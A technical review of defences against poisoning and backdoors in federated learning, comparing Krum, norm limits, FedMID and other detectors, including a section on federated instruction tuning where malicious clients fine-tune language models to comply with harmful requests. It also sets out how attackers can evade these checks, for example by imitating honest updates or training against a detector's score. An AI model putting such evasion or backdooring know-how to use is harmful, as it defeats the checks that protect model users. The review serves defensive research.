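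Let $\delta$ be a harmful update with the same squared length, $d\sigma^2$. The noise has no preferred direction, so the cross term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_i - \delta \rVert_2^2 = d\sigma^2 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = 2d\sigma^2 .$$

The harmful update is therefore as far from an honest client's update as two honest clients' updates are from each other, so Krum has no basis for ranking it last.

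Harmful updates become harder for Krum to detect as the model converges because honest clients stop agreeing on a direction. Che and colleagues emphasise that updates also shrink, but shrinking alone would not hide an attacker, because multiplying every update by the same number leaves Krum's ranking unchanged. Suppose that, earlier in training, each honest update consists of a shared step of squared length $3d\sigma^2$ plus the same noise as before. A harmful update of equal total length, at right angles to the shared step, has an expected squared distance of $8d\sigma^2$ from each honest update, compared with $2d\sigma^2$ between honest updates. It is twice as far away, which makes it easy to spot. This gap disappears once the shared step does.

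Comparing directions does not help in this model. Che and colleagues say that late in training, an honest update and a harmful one each have about a 50% chance of a negative cosine similarity with the average update. This is right if the average excludes the client's own update. Their filter includes it, so in a large network nearly every similarity is positive, at around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ clients. With ten clients, an honest update and a lone harmful one would both score about 0.32. The filter would therefore pass nearly every update instead of rejecting half, but it still could not tell honest updates from harmful ones.

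The argument depends partly on the assumption that every honest update has the same amount of noise, which may not hold for real clients. If it did, the squared distances between honest updates in a network with 200,000 parameters would vary by only about 0.3%, so even a harmful update that was 10% too long would be noticeable. But real clients have different amounts of data and take different numbers of steps, so the normal range of distances is much wider.

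The other assumption is that each honest client's update averages to zero. With non-IID data, the updates may cancel out across clients while each client's update still favours its own data. Gangwal and colleagues say that honest clients' updates keep a consistent direction from round to round, and their detector relies on this. It compares each client's update with that client's previous one, and sets the client's trust score to zero if the direction has turned by more than 90 degrees. If late updates were independent noise, an honest client would fail this test about half the time. The two papers therefore describe late honest updates in incompatible ways, and which description is closer to the truth probably depends on how uneven the data is.

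Che and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten clients and a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Two clients labelled pictures of dogs as cats. The table shows averages for rounds 21 to 50. Attack success is the percentage of dog pictures that the model classified as cats.

| Rule | Attack success | Dogs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.1 | 19.5 |
| Median | 34.8 | 28.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 37.8 | 31.3 |
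| Multi-Krum | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| FLTrust | 50.8 | 19.9 |

Multi-Krum's protection fell sharply after about 20 rounds, and over the later rounds it reduced attack success by only 5 percentage points. On a dataset of metal surface defects, attack success was higher with Multi-Krum (46.0%) than with plain averaging (40.8%). In a two-dimensional map of the updates, the malicious clients were separate from the honest ones in round 5 but mixed in with them in round 45.

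These experiments show the late failure but do not establish its cause. The paper does not report how long the updates were or whether honest ones had become noise. The attackers trained on wrong labels, and nothing forced their updates to match the honest ones in length. The map may also be misleading, because compressing many dimensions into two can make separate groups overlap.

### Thresholds that change meaning during training

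A fixed norm limit becomes looser as honest updates shrink during training, although Krum's ranking is unaffected. Suppose the limit is 3 and honest updates have a length of 2 early in training and 0.2 late in training. An update at the limit is at first 1.5 times as long as an honest one, and later 15 times as long. A limit of 0.3 would keep the later ratio at 1.5, but using it from the start would cut early honest updates to 15% of their length and slow training.

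The ratio of function distance to parameter distance can fall during training, as Benjamin and colleagues found. An update at the limit can therefore have less effect on the model's outputs even as it becomes more extreme compared with honest updates.

Thresholds do not carry over well between tasks either. In Malkani's hospital study, one rule shortened the part of each update that went beyond a set radius around a reference point. Malkani started with a radius equal to the median distance of honest updates from the previous combined update, and changed it only if another value clearly improved validation accuracy. The chosen radius was 0.03 for heart disease and for cancer survival, but 1.0 for skin lesions. A server that used 0.03 for skin lesions would have set the radius more than 30 times too small. The tasks used different kinds of model and different step sizes, so the size of an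 update depended on much more than whether the client was honest.

The server can instead recalculate the threshold in each round, as FLAME does by clipping updates to their median norm. This solves the problem of scale, but about half the updates are longer than the median in every round, even if all the clients are honest. Attackers can also influence the threshold if there are enough of them. One of the filters in Che and colleagues' system has a similar drawback. It rejects clients whose trust scores are in the bottom quarter, so it would reject about a quarter of the clients even if none were attackers.

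### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Distance-based rules have performed especially badly in federated instruction tuning, where clients fine-tune a shared language model on examples of requests and answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai et al., 2024) trained Llama 2-7B with ten clients for 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on ordinary conversations and three on harmful requests with compliant answers. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including Llama 3.1-8B. In both studies, each client trained a low-rank adapter on 500 examples.

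The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge classified as safe. The ordinary conversations came from the LMSYS-Chat dataset and the harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. DnC is a rule that finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it.

| Rule | Llama 2-7B (Ye and colleagues) | Llama 3.1-8B (Tao and colleagues) |
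|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 66.2 | 75.8 |
| Plain average | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Krum | 27.9 | not tested |
| Multi-Krum | not tested | 20.6 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| FLAME | not tested | 18.5 |

The best of the seven rules that Tao and colleagues tested recovered 2 of the 40 points the older model lost to the attack, and 6 of the 61 points the newer one lost. When honest clients used conversations from another dataset, WildChat, all seven rules did worse than plain averaging.

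Ye and colleagues say in their abstract that existing defences improve safety by at most 4 points, but their tables show larger gains. In one case, DnC raised safety by 15 points, from 30.6% to 45.6%, on a simpler measure that searches answers for set phrases. This was still well below the 79.0% reached without attackers. Larger federations made little difference. In a run with 100 clients, the judge rated 14.0% of answers safe with Krum and 9.4% with plain averaging, compared with 54.6% without attackers.

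Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to clients learning similar things. Honest clients train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients do the same with harmful requests. In a more varied federation, six clients used three ordinary datasets and four used two harmful ones. The cosine similarities between updates formed no clear groups, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients. Two updates can evidently be very similar and still lead to opposite behaviour on requests that matter for safety.

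The tests also put these rules at a disadvantage unrelated to language models, because the server sampled only three of the ten clients per round. Krum's guarantee covers one attacker only when there are at least five participants. In about 18% of rounds, attackers made up at least two of the three participants, so no rule that relies on an honest majority could have worked. The results are therefore weaker evidence about Krum or the median in general, but the small samples do not explain why the similarities formed no groups.

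Tao and colleagues also found that the updates contained information about which clients were malicious. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, using only the $B$ factors of the adapters in the model's first layer. When the server reduced the weight of clients that the classifier flagged, the judge rated between 66.0% and 77.1% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers safe, depending on the version of the method, compared with 20.6% for Multi-Krum in the same test. A linear classifier can detect an attack that Euclidean distance misses because it learns which combinations of parameters separate the two groups, while Euclidean distance counts every parameter equally.

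However, the classifier's training examples came from the same datasets as the attack, though not from the same samples, so it might miss a different attack. The clients' adapters also had to start from the same random values as the adapters in its training data, because the effect of $B$ depends on $A$. A classifier trained for one language model may not work for another.

The classifier flagged an update if the estimated probability of malice was at least 0.8, and the precision of these flags fell steadily as training continued. Shrinking updates cannot be the direct cause, because Tao and colleagues scaled every update to length 1 before classifying it. The directions of the updates must have changed as well, so recalculating a norm limit in each round would not have fixed the problem.

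In two versions of their method, Tao and colleagues stop updating the clients' scores after round 20. This avoids the unreliable later judgments, but a client that behaves well for 20 rounds can then send bad updates without lowering its score. In a third version, each client trains a second adapter from a fixed starting point, and the server uses it only for detection. This version's precision stayed stable, and it had the best safety score, 77.1%. But it relies on clients honestly training both adapters on the same data.

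### What distance-based rules can still do

Distance-based rules greatly improve accuracy under crude attacks. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) used ten clients with IID data, five of which turned malicious in round 15. When these clients reversed the sign of their updates, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.9% with plain averaging and 65.5% with Multi-Krum, a distance-based rule. When they added random noise, mean accuracy was 12.2% with plain averaging and 65.4% with Multi-Krum. Plain averaging reached 67.3% without an attack.

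Krum's theoretical guarantee does not cover five attackers among ten clients, so these successes went beyond it. When the malicious clients trained on systematically changed labels, however, Multi-Krum still reached 65.1% on CIFAR-10 but fell on MNIST from 98.5% without an attack to 49.8%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that Krum fails when malicious updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. The median and the trimmed mean failed against all three attacks, but both rules need an honest majority, and half the clients were malicious.

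Multi-Krum also stopped some backdoors in Han and colleagues' non-IID experiments. It reduced attack success from 48.1% to 0.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.1% to 19.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it reduced attack success only from 50.9% to 40.4%, and on a set of house-number photographs it did not help.

Norm limits also restrict how much any one client can change the global model, even if the server cannot identify attackers. If $n$ equally weighted clients take part and the limit is $M$, one client can move the model by at most $M/n$ per round, which is 0.1 with 30 clients and a limit of 3. Plain averaging has no such limit. An attacker could still move the model by 10 in total, but would have to take part in at least 100 rounds.

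Forcing attackers to keep their updates close to those of honest clients can weaken an untargeted attack. Han and colleagues tested this kind of restricted attack on CIFAR-10, where plain averaging reached 71.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 66.9% and the geometric median 59.4%. They explain that the restricted updates could do little damage, so removing them brought little benefit, while rules that removed honest clients by mistake lost accuracy. The backdoor version of the attack still succeeded 52.0% of the time with plain averaging and 23.2% with Multi-Krum.

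## Detectors that compare what client models do

To compare client models by their behaviour, a server has to choose what inputs to run them on, what to record about each model, and what to compare that record with. Recent detectors differ widely in these choices. Some run the models on random noise, while others need labelled examples that resemble the clients' data. Some use only the final outputs, while others also use the hidden layers.

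### How FedMID scores a client

FedMID, the detector Han and colleagues developed alongside their experiments on drifting parameters, needs no real data. The server creates its probe set by drawing every pixel value from a standard normal distribution. The main experiments used 500 of these noise images.

Using noise images protects privacy and means the server doesn't need a suitable public dataset. But the clients' models were not trained on such images, so their hidden layers may respond in unusual ways. Batch-normalization layers normally standardise each unit's values with a mean and standard deviation stored during training. FedMID reduces the problem by using the mean and standard deviation from the noise images instead.

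For example, suppose a unit's values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on photographs, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on noise. If the noise values are normalised with the stored figures, they cluster tightly around −2, and the next ReLU might set nearly all of them to zero. If they are normalised with the noise images' own figures, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as on photographs. This second method adjusts each unit separately, so combinations of units may still respond to noise in ways they never would to photographs. It also leaves the stored figures out of the comparison, so a client could corrupt them without changing its score.

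The server then measures how far apart each client's model places every pair of noise images. Let $z_{i,k}^{(l)}$ be the activations of layer $l$ in client $i$'s model on input $k$. For each layer, the server computes a matrix of distances between inputs, and then the mean absolute difference between two clients' matrices:

$$S_i^{(l)}[k,m] = \lVert z_{i,k}^{(l)} - z_{i,m}^{(l)} \rVert_2, \qquad D^{(l)}(i,j) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k,m} \big|\, S_i^{(l)}[k,m] - S_j^{(l)}[k,m] \,\big| ,$$

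where $N$ is the number of inputs.

The order of the units has no effect on these matrices. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (1, 4) for one image and (3, 0) for another. The distance between the images is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47. If another client has the same units in the opposite order, its activations are (4, 1) and (0, 3), and the distance is still 4.47 because reordering the units only rearranges the terms of the sum under the square root. Comparing the two clients' activations for the first image directly would give a distance of 4.24, even though the clients compute the same function.

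Rescaling a ReLU unit does change the distances in its layer, so FedMID can find a difference between two models with identical outputs.

FedMID compares the distances between a model's outputs for different inputs, so it can also fail to distinguish models that give different answers. It includes the logits, the raw scores for each class, to catch attackers who alter only the last layer. But the order of the units in that layer determines the answer. If an attacker swapped the output weights for "cat" and "dog", the model would swap those two labels in its answers, but the distances would all stay the same. Comparing the two clients' logits directly would reveal the swap.

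A client's anomaly score for a layer is the median of its distances to the other clients. Han and colleagues chose the median because malicious clients often resemble each other. Suppose five honest clients are all 1 apart, and two identical attackers are 3 away from each of them. An attacker's distances are 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, while an honest client's are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. The median is 3 for the attacker and 1 for the honest client, whereas the means are closer together, at 2.5 and 1.67.

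Next, the server rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over all layers, so that a layer with large activations cannot dominate. It converts the result into a normality score $u_i$, which is 0 for the most unusual client and 1 for the most typical one, and then into a weight:

$$a_i = \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + 0.5\Big)\Big).$$

A normality score below about 0.38 gives a weight of 0, and a score above about 0.62 gives a weight of 1. The server also raises the weights of the more typical half of the clients to 1 and sets the weight of the most unusual client to 0. It then adds up the weighted updates and divides the sum by the number of clients with a weight above zero. The most unusual client in each round therefore has no influence, even if every client is honest.

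Two attackers working together might exploit the rescaling. Suppose five clients have anomaly scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 100 in every layer, and the last two are malicious. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.01 and 1. The server would drop the most extreme client but give the other attacker full weight. None of the attacks in the paper used this tactic.

### FedMID against parameter-based rules

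Han and colleagues tested FedMID on four image datasets with 20 clients, four of them malicious, over 100 rounds. Ten clients took part in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 determined how unevenly the classes were distributed. Some attackers trained on random labels, while others planted a backdoor by adding a small pattern to the corner of their training images and changing the labels to a target class. In the restricted attack described earlier, the attackers also knew the average and spread of the honest updates.

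The paper ranks twelve rules, including plain averaging, on each measure of accuracy or attack success. FedMID had an average rank of 2.0, followed by Multi-Krum with 4.9. Plain averaging had 6.6 and the coordinate-wise median 10.3. Ranks do not show the size of the differences, which varied a lot. The table gives the success rate of the ordinary backdoor attack in percent. FedCPA is an earlier parameter-based rule, also by Han and colleagues, that compares which parameters matter most in each client's update.

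| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.9 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 96.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.8 | 0.7 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.4 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| FedCPA | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.7 |
| FedMID | 11.8 | 0.6 | 20.9 | 0.6 |

FedMID's 11.8% on CIFAR-10 probably means that almost nothing of the backdoor remained. If the test images include some from the target class, even a clean model would assign about 10% of all the test images to that class. On SVHN, the backdoor barely worked against plain averaging, so no rule could improve on it by much.

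FedMID did well in conditions that make parameter distance less reliable. When clients trained for ten epochs per round instead of one, the backdoor succeeded 10.4% of the time with FedMID and 45.2% with Multi-Krum. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25, which makes the data more uneven, the rates were 22.0% and 54.4%. But FedCPA also kept the rate down to 10.6% with ten local epochs, so some of Multi-Krum's weakness seems to come from treating all parameters alike rather than from using parameters.

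Parameter-based rules sometimes did better than FedMID. When attackers trained on random labels, FedCPA was ahead in accuracy on three of the four datasets, though by less than 0.2 percentage points. Bucketing with the geometric median had the highest accuracy on the other dataset, CIFAR-100, and beat FedMID by 1.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet. In the untargeted version of the restricted attack, FLTrust reached 72.3% accuracy, plain averaging 71.6% and FedMID 71.4%. Accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points over the last ten rounds, so these three results are effectively equal. In the backdoor version, FedMID reduced attack success to 11.9%, compared with 23.2% for Multi-Krum.

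With 30 clients instead of 20, the ordinary backdoor succeeded 29.3% of the time against FedMID and 25.1% against FedCPA. Without attackers, FedMID's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.0%, about a percentage point below plain averaging. A training round took 22% longer with FedMID than with plain averaging, and 6% longer with Multi-Krum. Han and colleagues did not test federations in which more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

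Some of the attackers tested against FedMID knew about the defence. They trained on poisoned data while trying to keep their models' hidden activations on random inputs close to those of the global model. With untargeted poisoning, this reduced FedMID's accuracy from 74.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.7% to 34.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy did not fall on the other two datasets. Multi-Krum reached 72.8% on CIFAR-10 against the simpler attack, so an attacker who prepares for FedMID can remove its advantage over a defence the attacker has not prepared for.

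Stronger attacks are possible. Han and colleagues had the attackers imitate the global model, although FedMID compares clients with each other, and did not tune the balance between imitation and poisoning. An attacker could instead train directly against an estimate of the FedMID score.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also compares relations between inputs, but it uses only the models' outputs and needs clean data. The server takes several examples from each class and computes the cosine similarity between each model's outputs for every pair of examples. Two clients are close if their tables of similarities are strongly correlated. The server removes clients that are much more isolated than their nearest neighbours, then repeats the search among the rest until it finds no more outliers. Repeating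 the search should make it harder for an extreme attacker to hide a milder one.

Across 30 attack configurations with images and text, the method had an average F1 score of 97.6%. F1 is high only if the server catches most malicious clients and rarely flags honest ones. But swapping two classes in the output would also leave these similarities unchanged.

### Comparing which units are active

*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* reduces each activation to a single bit, which records whether a ReLU unit is on for an input $x$, meaning that its value before the ReLU is positive. The measure is unaffected by reordering the units, and also by rescaling them, since rescaling does not change whether a unit is on.

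The server computes the affinity between two inputs as the share of a layer's units that are in the same state for both:

$$K_l(k,m) = 1 - \frac{H\big(a_l(x_k),\, a_l(x_m)\big)}{n_l} .$$

Here $a_l(x)$ is the layer's pattern of ones and zeros, $H$ counts the positions where two patterns differ, and $n_l$ is the number of units. In a layer of four units, the patterns 1010 and 1001 differ in two positions, so their affinity is 0.5. Next, the server compares the client's affinities with those of the global model, and combines the layers in order:

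$$d_l = \lVert K_l^{\text{global}} - K_l^{\text{client}} \rVert_F, \qquad D = d_1 + e^{-\beta d_1} d_2 + e^{-\beta (d_1 + d_2)} d_3 + \dots$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices. The exponential factors reduce the influence of later layers when earlier ones disagree. The reasoning is that later layers refine the divisions made by earlier ones, so their differences mean little if the earlier divisions don't match.

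With the paper's settings of $\beta = 1$ and 128 probe inputs, this reduction can be severe. If every affinity between two different inputs changes by 0.01 in the first layer, $d_1$ is about 1.3 and the second layer keeps 28% of its weight. If every affinity changes by 0.05, $d_1$ is about 6.4 and the second layer keeps less than 0.2%. A harmful change in the later layers could then have almost no effect on the total. Doubling the number of probe inputs would roughly double $d_1$, so keeping the same balance between layers would require a new $\beta$.

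To find unusual clients, the server subtracts the median divergence from each client's divergence and divides the result by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the divergences from their median. Suppose five clients have divergences of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 5.0. The median is 2.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the last client scores 28. If its divergence were 500 instead, the other four scores would not change. An extreme client therefore cannot hide a milder one by increasing the divisor, as it might in FedMID.

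The experiments used a small network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One of ten clients, chosen at random, had training images distorted by, for example, noise, rotation or blurring. In both experiments, this client's scores were consistently far higher than the others'. The results appear only in graphs, with no detection threshold or false-alarm rate.

None of the clients was an attacker, and the paper leaves adversarial settings to future work. It also tested detection only on moderately uneven data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. In a separate experiment with a parameter of 0.1 and no distorted images, some honest clients persistently differed from the rest. The measure can therefore show that a client is unusual, but not whether its update is harmful. Because the measure compares each client's model with the global model, a client that sent the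 global model back unchanged would have a divergence of zero.

### Using labelled data on the server

A server with labelled examples can check whether a client model's answers are correct. In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, the server computes each client model's average loss on trusted data, splits the losses into two groups, and averages the models in the lower group. The split starts from the lowest and highest losses and assigns each of the others to the nearer one. With losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 1.9 and 2.1, the server would keep the first three models. The server does not need to know how many attackers there are, and the method requires only one honest client.

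A short argument shows why attackers have limited power over the average loss. Let $f$ be the true average loss and $f_S$ the server's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest estimated loss, and $h$ clients are honest, then

$$f(\phi^{t+1}) \;\le\; f_S(\phi^{t+1}) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f_S(\theta_i) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f(\theta_i) + 2\delta .$$

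The middle step holds because the lowest loss among all the models cannot exceed the honest clients' average loss, so the bound does not depend on the malicious models. Unlike Krum's guarantee, this one is directly about how well the model performs. However, it assumes that the server keeps a single model. The tested method averages a group of models, and an average of good models can perform worse than each of them. The bound also covers only average loss, so a model that satisfies it could still contain a backdoor.

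In the tests described earlier, with IID data and half the clients malicious, the method reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST when the attackers trained on changed labels, about twice Multi-Krum's accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 88.7%, compared with 43.1% for Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10 the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other under every attack. The method detects changed labels easily because training on them directly raises the loss on correctly labelled data. The server also had about 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images, as many as each client held and about 50 times as many as FLTrust is designed to need.

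Because the method always splits the clients into two groups, it discards some of them even when nobody is malicious. If four clients had losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.38, it would drop the last one. This did little harm with IID data, where accuracy without attackers was within half a point of plain averaging. With non-IID data, it might keep dropping the same unusual hospital or phone user. Kritharakis and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work.

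Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2024) tested non-IID data in *Federated Behavioural Planes* and found that errors alone do not reliably identify malicious clients, because honest ones may also perform poorly on the server's examples. Their defence, Federated Behavioural Shields, therefore also compares counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that would change a model's decision. For example, two models may both refuse a loan to someone who earns 30,000 but have very different counterfactuals, because one would approve the loan at 32,000 and the other only at 60,000.

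Each client trains a second network to generate counterfactuals and sends it to the server along with the classifier. The server runs both on its own labelled data. It summarises the client's errors as a point $e_i$ in two dimensions, where the origin means no errors, and measures the average distance $\bar\ell_i$ between the client's counterfactuals and everyone else's. The weight of client $i$ is proportional to

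$$\big(1 - \min(\lVert e_i \rVert, 1)\big) \times \frac{1}{\bar\ell_i} .$$

If one client has $\lVert e_i \rVert = 0.2$ and $\bar\ell_i = 1$, and another has 0.6 and 4, the products are 0.8 and 0.1, so the first client gets eight times as much weight. The server averages these weights over the last 30 rounds so that one bad round doesn't ruin an honest client's standing.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested this on two medical datasets and a reduced version of MNIST with 10,000 coloured digits. The server held 89 examples for the breast cancer dataset and 500 for each of the other two. A fifth of the clients were malicious. They flipped labels, trained to increase the loss, sent a noisy copy of the global model, or reversed the direction of the global model's previous update. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over these four attacks and a run with no attack.

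| Rule | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Reduced MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.9 | 70.6 | 58.8 |
| Median | 92.6 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.4 | 69.0 | 72.2 |
| Errors only | 95.0 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| Counterfactuals only | 95.3 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Errors and counterfactuals | 95.8 | 72.4 | 76.4 |

The combined rule had the best average on both medical datasets, but on the digits, including errors made it worse than using counterfactuals alone. The trimmed mean also beat the combined rule against reversed updates on the digits, 79.5% to 74.6%. Without the 30-round average, errors alone had almost no advantage over the best parameter-based rule on either medical dataset.

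Part of the improvement in the table came from weighting honest clients better rather than from stopping attacks. With no attackers, counterfactuals alone gave 84.2% on the digits, compared with 79.6% for plain averaging.

Training the second network also adds computation and communication. An attacker could perhaps train that network honestly and poison only the classifier, but none of the four attacks did this.

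### Probing for hidden backdoors

Decentralised federated learning has no server to check models, so some of the clients have to do it. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026), selected clients test their neighbours' models for signs of a backdoor. These clients keep their test inputs secret so that attackers cannot train models to pass the tests.

One test measures a model's confidence on meaningless inputs, such as random words. A clean classifier should be unsure about them, whereas a backdoor may push many inputs towards the attacker's chosen class. For a problem with $C$ classes, the score is

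$$\max_x\ p_{\max}(x)\left(1 - \frac{H(x)}{\log C}\right),$$

where $p_{\max}(x)$ is the highest class probability and $H(x)$ is now the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. With five equally likely classes the score is 0. If one class has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.025, it is about 0.64. Pan and Tang point out that uneven client data also makes entropy vary a great deal, which can hide the difference between honest and malicious models.

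An attacker could train the model to be unsure about all random inputs. Pan and Tang argue that the model would then need a sharp boundary around normal data to keep the backdoor working. Their next test therefore adds a little noise to the model's hidden features for normal inputs and measures the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the noise. A sharp boundary should make the predictions change more.

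The remaining test uses a statistic called kurtosis to look for a few unusually strong activations. Kurtosis is 1 if half the units in a layer have the value −1 and half have 1, but about 98 if one unit in 100 has the value 10 and the rest have 0. Pan and Tang reason that a barely visible trigger can change the model's answer only if some weights are very large, so some activations on ordinary inputs will be large too. However, their proof is about the raw fourth power of the activations. Kurtosis divides by the overall spread, so it would not rise if the attacker enlarged all the activations in the layer equally.

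To get a score for each result, the auditor subtracts the neighbours' median, ignores the sign, and divides by the median absolute deviation. If a neighbour's three scores are $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, its reward for the round is $e^{-(Z_1+Z_2+Z_3)}$. This formula is harsh because, by definition, at least half the neighbours score 1 or more on each test, and a score of 1 on all three gives a reward of only 0.05. A neighbour that is unusually *unsure* about nonsense is penalised as much as one that is equally far from the median in the suspicious direction.

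Rewards change a neighbour's trust score gradually, and the auditor averages only models from neighbours whose trust score is above a threshold. Each round, the auditor tests a limited number of neighbours. It favours trusted ones but gives extra chances to those it has seldom tested, so an honest client can recover from a bad start. Clients that are not auditors give most of their weight to models from neighbouring auditors.

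Pan and Tang tested this on 20 clients that trained a small language model to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories. The attackers confined the backdoor to a small part of the model and made the rest resemble an honest update, so the overall distance looked normal. Only a fifth of the clients were auditors, whereas every honest client used the rival defences, which included Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME. Pan and Tang call their method "highly competitive" with the best existing defences, which is a weaker claim than saying it beats them. They also say that secret inputs make targeted evasion practically impossible, but they argue this rather than prove it. An attacker who could guess what kinds of inputs the auditors use might still train against similar ones.

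### Differences in data and threats

The six methods need very different data, and their tests cover different threats.

| Method | What it compares | Data needed for checking | Threats tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMID | Distances between inputs in each layer | None, only random noise | Random labels, backdoors, and attackers who imitate honest updates or know the defence |
| Representational dissimilarity | Similarities between outputs for pairs of inputs | Clean examples of each class | Backdoors |
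| Activation-pattern divergence | Which units are active, relative to the global model | 128 real inputs, no labels | One client with distorted images, no attackers |
| Federated Behavioural Shields | Errors and counterfactuals | 89 or 500 labelled examples | Flipped labels, increased loss, noise and reversed updates |
| Loss-based clustering | Average loss | Thousands of labelled examples | Changed labels, noise and reversed updates |
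| Active auditing | Confidence on nonsense, stability under noise, and kurtosis | Secret artificial inputs and some clean ones | Backdoors designed to pass distance checks |

These tests overlap too little to rank the methods. Loss-based clustering beat Multi-Krum by a wide margin with half the clients malicious, but only on IID data and without backdoors. FedMID has the broadest evidence, but no more than a quarter of the clients in its tests were malicious.

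Labels can make up for some of FedMID's weaknesses. A model with "cat" and "dog" swapped would have a high loss on labelled pictures of cats and dogs, even though its distances between inputs were normal. But a backdoored model can answer every ordinary labelled example correctly while its hidden layers differ from those of honest clients. A server with a small labelled dataset could run both checks on the same models, since neither requires changing how clients train.

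## What tests on sample inputs miss

A server that runs client models on a probe set can see how they behave on those inputs, and has to infer how they behave on all others. The inference is weakest for rare behaviour. Suppose two models differ on a fraction $p$ of inputs. One random input fails to show the difference with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent inputs all fail to show it with probability

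$$(1-p)^N .$$

If the models differ on one input in 1,000, a probe set of 128 inputs misses the difference 88% of the time. This falls to 37% with 1,000 inputs and 5% with 3,000. If the models differ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the server needs about $3/p$ inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the difference at least once. For a behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000, the server needs about 30,000 inputs, or 3 million predictions for 100 clients. A few hundred images may be enough to estimate an average function distance, but they are far too few to detect such rare differences reliably.

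Averaging can hide a backdoor even when the probe set includes an input that triggers it. Suppose honest models typically have a function distance of 0.1, and a backdoored model is otherwise similar but gives the opposite answer with full confidence on one input in 1,000. The backdoor raises the average squared difference from 0.01 to 0.012, which raises the distance only from 0.10 to 0.11. The server could instead check the largest difference on any single input, but honest models also give completely different answers on a few ambiguous pictures.

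### Backdoors with unseen triggers

If the trigger never occurs in the distribution from which the server draws its probes, then $p = 0$ and no probe will contain it. Parameters may then be more informative than outputs.

Suppose a model computes a score for "bird" as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black (0) in every ordinary picture. A malicious client raises $w_2$ from 0 to 20. The function distance on ordinary pictures is zero, while the parameter distance is 20. Anyone who whitens that pixel ($x_2 = 1$) raises the score by 20.

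A cautious attacker would make a smaller change. If honest updates have a length of about 0.45, an extra change of 0.1 to $w_2$ lengthens the update only to 0.46, which no norm limit would catch. But any change to $w_2$ would still be suspicious, because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$ and plain gradient descent on ordinary pictures never changes it. Larger networks seldom separate the trigger this cleanly from everything else.

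Training a backdoor into a model often also changes some of its answers to inputs without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' detector that compares similarities between outputs relies on these side effects. It used 100 test examples per class, none of which contained triggers. When 40% of the clients were malicious, it kept attack success to at most 2.6% on three image datasets and 4.9% on two text datasets.

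These attacks were not subtle, however. On the image datasets, attackers poisoned 20% of their training data and trained for ten epochs per round instead of five. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisoned less, to stay close to honest behaviour, would barely affect the global model. They don't support this with an experiment, and a weak backdoor could still build up over many rounds.

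In theory, an attacker can avoid side effects altogether. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can contain a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing on chosen inputs would reveal.

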